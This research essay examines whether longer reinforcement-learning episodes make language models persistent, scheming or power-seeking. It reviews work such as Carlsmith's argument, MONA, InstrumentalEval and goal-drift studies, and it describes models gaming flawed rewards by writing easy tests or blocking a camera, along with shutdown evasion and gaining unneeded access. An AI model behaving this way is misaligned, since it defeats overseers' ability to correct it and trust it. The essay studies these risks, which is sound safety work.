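In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examined whether a model might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Such a model would need a goal that extends beyond the training episode. His basic argument against expecting such a goal is equally strong for short and long episodes. Training on month-long tasks puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the month. If the model gave up reward within the month for something later, training would make that behaviour less likely.

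Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so it would have more of the skills that a long-term goal relies on. He also suspects that a model used to planning a year ahead is more likely to end up planning indefinitely far ahead, but he calls this intuition very hazy and doesn't know how to justify it.

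A LessWrong essay from May 2026, *power seeking agents will likely be developed*, predicts more confidently that long tasks will produce agents that choose actions by their consequences and therefore seek power. Training a model to predict text doesn't reward a word for its effect on later events, but reinforcement learning rewards each action for its contribution to the final result, including through its later effects. On longer tasks, more of an action's value comes from these later effects. This outcome is especially likely, the essay argues, if reinforcement learning takes up more of the training and the tasks demand general problem-solving. The essay also notes that habits learned from human text may hold this back for a while.

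Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that longer episodes would give models goals that extend far beyond the episode. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers might run reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most, and that he would expect a model trained this way to seek a high score within that time. A motive for taking over the world, he argued, would require a much longer-term goal. He thinks short-term deception could plausibly develop into something more ambitious but doesn't expect this by default.

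*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on a philosophical objection from Dmitri Gallow, who argues that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a harmful way without making substantial assumptions about what they want. Long training could justify such an assumption, but only if someone showed that it changes what models want.

Carlsmith and Shah both measure episodes in calendar time rather than by the length of the reasoning or interaction. For example, at 50 tokens per second, a model writes a 20,000-token proof in under seven minutes. Before applying the argument to language models, we need to decide which feature of a long episode would make a model persistent.

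### What would have to be long?

Three training tasks help to separate the possible answers. A model could write a proof with 20,000 tokens of thinking and no tools, write the same proof with ten calls to a calculator, or work on the week-long software project, making hundreds of calls to edit files, install programs and run tests. For now, we can assume that each task has one reward, at the end.

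**Long reasoning alone may be enough to train persistence.** Early in a proof, the model might decide to prove a lemma, spend 5,000 tokens on an approach that fails, and return to the lemma by another route. The final reward then reinforces every token of that effort, including the model's return to the subgoal after a setback. Everything the model writes later also builds on its early choice. But a proof offers no resources to acquire, and the model loses only tokens when it drops a bad idea. It is easier to see how training on proofs would make a model determined than how it would make a model gather resources.

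**Interaction may be necessary for models to learn to pursue goals more persistently.** In the software project, a program installed on Monday can make Friday's work easier, and a file deleted on Monday may be gone for good. The model also meets obstacles that it didn't create and can't remove by thinking. On this view, a high interaction length isn't enough, because the model's actions must also have lasting effects. The ten calculator calls return results but change nothing outside the model, whereas a single file edit can affect every later step.

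**The delay between an action and the results it is rewarded for may matter most.** Suppose two companies train models on the same week-long software project, with the same number of thoughts and tool calls. One rewards every action according to the tests on the last day, while the other rewards each action only for how good it looks at the time. Only the first company's training makes a choice on Monday more likely because of Friday's test results. Steeply discounting later rewards would weaken this effect.

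| Training task | If reasoning length is enough | If interaction is necessary | If the reach of the reward matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof without tools | Trains persistence | Does not | Trains it within the proof |
| Proof with a calculator | Trains it about as much | Barely, since the calls change nothing outside the model | Same as without the calculator |
| Week-long software project | Only if it involves long thinking | Trains it strongly | Strongly with one final reward, barely with separate ones |

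Carlsmith's definition of an episode fits the last of these views. He distinguishes the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences, from whatever unit developers call an episode. In his example, an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving 10 to the next day's agent. If training treats each day as a separate episode, the agent should learn to take the 1. Agents trained with common policy-gradient methods do learn this. But in experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave the reward away almost 90% of the time, even though the method was supposed to ignore later days. The period that shapes the model may therefore differ from the episode length developers specify.

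### Changing only how far the reward reaches

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of how many steps a reward covers. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step coding problems. The model first wrote ten test cases and earned a reward if another model judged them valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforced the earlier step of writing tests. The model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, so even bad programs passed. MONA used the same rewards but trained each step only on its own reward. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, according to separate, high-quality tests.

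The experiment supports the view that reach matters, because the tasks, the rewards and the number of steps didn't change. It also shows why lasting effects matter, since the easy tests helped the model only because they were still there when it wrote the program.

A second experiment used more steps and varied how many future steps the training took into account. An agent on a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for any other move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, but the agent could score twice by using one block to obstruct the camera. The agent was more likely to do this when the training took more future steps into account. Taking more steps into account also tended to improve ordinary performance, so developers have a reason to do it.

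Neither experiment closely resembles a week-long project. The coding task has only two steps, and the grid agent isn't a language model. Farquhar and colleagues also told Gemini that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and this prompt may have affected how it learned. Both experiments measured exploitation of a flawed reward, not persistence in pursuing a goal.

Limiting the reach also doesn't guarantee short-term goals. In *Non-myopia stories*, a model that earns a daily reward for collecting stamps might still acquire long-term goals by simulating a person who has them. Carlsmith raises a problem more relevant to MONA, whose rewards can include an overseer's judgement of how useful a step will be later. If people reward a model today for actions that seem likely to raise profits in a year, they direct its attention to the distant future even though the episode is short.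 They may also be unable to tell a harmless long-term goal from a harmful one. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to remove the incentive for multi-step schemes, and accept that a model might pursue them for other reasons.

### Does practice in thinking carry over to long tasks?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* separated two ways of making a task longer. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. A task could have many turns with one word each or a single turn with many words. The model always knew what to do next and didn't have to make a plan, so the test measured whether it could carry one out.

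Without thinking, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. One reason was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, including in larger models. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into a model's history, its accuracy at turn 100 was lower when more of the totals were wrong.

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Within a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could add up over 100. GPT-5 did best in that 2025 test, adding up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy.

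This is some evidence that training models to reason at length also helps them over many turns. But the models were thinking during the test, so the benefit may come from that thinking rather than from the training. The Qwen3 models also didn't refer back to their earlier answers while thinking, which may be why errors in those answers did no harm. Ignoring earlier errors is useful for adding numbers, but it is almost the opposite of keeping to a plan.

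More completed steps don't imply a stronger drive to finish, either. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999. A small gain in accuracy makes the model last ten times as long, with no change in what it is trying to do.

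The Qwen3 thinking models needed further training before they used tools, which suggests that thinking and interaction require separate training. But models trained on DeepTool's one-step episodes could still make several calls in a row, so multi-step behaviour doesn't always require long training episodes.

### Why METR's time horizon is a different measure

The research organisation METR publishes a widely used measure of "time horizon", which is easy to confuse with the length of training episodes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2025, o3's time horizon was about 110 minutes.

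The 110 minutes are human working time and don't measure how long o3 worked, how many tokens it wrote or how many tools it called. A proof that takes a mathematician a day could have an interaction length of zero. Checking 10,000 records by hand could take a person a week, while an agent might do it with one short program. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

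The time a task takes people doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

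A growing time horizon is also not evidence that training episodes have become longer. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better reliability, reasoning, tool use and adaptation to mistakes. Training on short tasks could improve all of these.

### Instrumental goals during reinforcement learning

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built the InstrumentalEval benchmark to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used it to evaluate an open reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

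| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate of instrumental answers rose and then fell well below its starting point. Compared with the model before preference training, the final model stopped giving instrumental answers in 13 scenarios and started giving them in only three. The rate for a larger version with 32 billion parameters fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested that version only before preference training and at the end.

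Most of the early rise came during preference training, not reinforcement learning. At the peak, the model gave instrumental answers in 16 more scenarios than at the start, and ten of those had already appeared by then. The peak is uncertain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model.

The fall may also be due to the limit on answer length. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. If training lengthened the model's thinking, later versions may have reached the limit more often before describing a plan. Alparslan and colleagues don't mention this when they discuss the paper's limitations.

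The results count against the simple claim that more reinforcement learning always makes instrumental reasoning more common. The experiment did not vary episode length, so the results are much less informative about its effect. Step 200 is the 200th update to the model, not the 200th step the model took on a task. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct maths and code give a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. If so, a model trained on week-long projects could behave quite differently.

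### Longer examples and different harnesses

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, come closer to varying the length of training episodes. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's work in a computer terminal. Every copy learned from the same examples, but the researchers cut the examples off at different lengths for different copies. They then gave each copy eight attempts at every task in a benchmark.

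| Length of examples | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after recovering from a failure | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 tokens | 78 | 24 | 61 | 10 hours |
| About 8,000 tokens | 97 | 25 | 72 | 22 hours |
| About 12,000 tokens | 111 | 29 | 82 | 35 hours |
| About 16,000 tokens | 110 | 26 | 83 | 51 hours |

Dang and colleagues conclude that training on short examples makes agents stop too soon and that training on very long ones makes them too persistent. The evidence for harm from short examples is fairly good, but the evidence for excessive persistence is thin. Successful attempts took an average of 12.7 steps after training on the longest examples, compared with 10.8 after training on 12,000-token examples, but an agent that recovers from more difficult problems would also take more steps. A better test would check whether the agent continues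 when it should stop.

The longer examples also contained more text to learn from, so the amount of training increased with length. Raising a token limit lengthens both the thinking and the interaction, which makes it impossible to separate their effects.

Still, the experiment poses a problem for the view that persistence depends only on how far the reward extends. The model learned to reproduce examples without any reward, yet longer examples were associated with more recoveries. Models may learn to persist partly by imitating examples of persistent work.

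Persistence can also change without any training. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct, valid items, which an outside program counted. Agents often stopped before they had enough. On one kind of task, a harness that tracked verified progress reached 69% to 78% success. On another, a harness that tracked the remaining work reached 25% to 50%, while standard harnesses completed none. An agent that gives up early may have lost count rather than lacked determination.

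How well an agent keeps to its goal also depends on the text it has already read. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents that continue from the history of a weaker agent that has strayed from its goal often stray too. The paper adds that agents that can't hold on to a goal for long are less able to carry out a lengthy deception, and that more persistent ones might resist correction.

### The missing comparison

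None of these experiments isolates the length of training episodes from the type of task, the reward and the strength of the model, which in practice tend to change along with it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that training episodes for reasoning are usually one response of about 500 to 30,000 tokens, while those for agents have 10 to 100 or more turns and often exceed 100,000 tokens. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks often kept trying where earlier models had stopped, but it includes no controlled comparison.

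A better experiment would train three copies of one model to repair the same faulty programs:

- **Long thinking:** the prompt contains all the code, and the model thinks at length before writing its repair in a single response.
- **Many actions with one reward:** the model opens files, edits them and runs tests, and the final result determines the reward for every action.
- **Many actions with separate rewards:** the model has the same tools, but each action earns only an immediate reward, as in MONA.

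If long reasoning is enough to make a model persistent, the copy that only thinks should be about as persistent on new tasks as the copy that takes many actions for one final reward. If persistence comes from interaction, both copies that train with tools should be more persistent than the one that only thinks. If it depends mostly on how many actions each reward covers, the copy with one final reward should be more persistent than the copy with separate rewards.

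Researchers couldn't fix the length of each episode exactly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a language model's own behaviour determines when its response ends, so length is partly a result of training as well as an influence on it. Researchers could limit the length, choose tasks that need many steps and record the thinking and calls each copy used. They would also have to compare the copies at similar levels of ability, because a more capable model has better reason to continue after a setback.

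The test tasks should distinguish useful persistence from harmful persistence. Users usually want a model to try another repair after one fails. Persistence is harmful when the model continues after the user tells it to stop, keeps working on a task it has good evidence is impossible, or obtains access that the task doesn't require. A model could become much better at recovering from failed repairs without doing any of these things more often.
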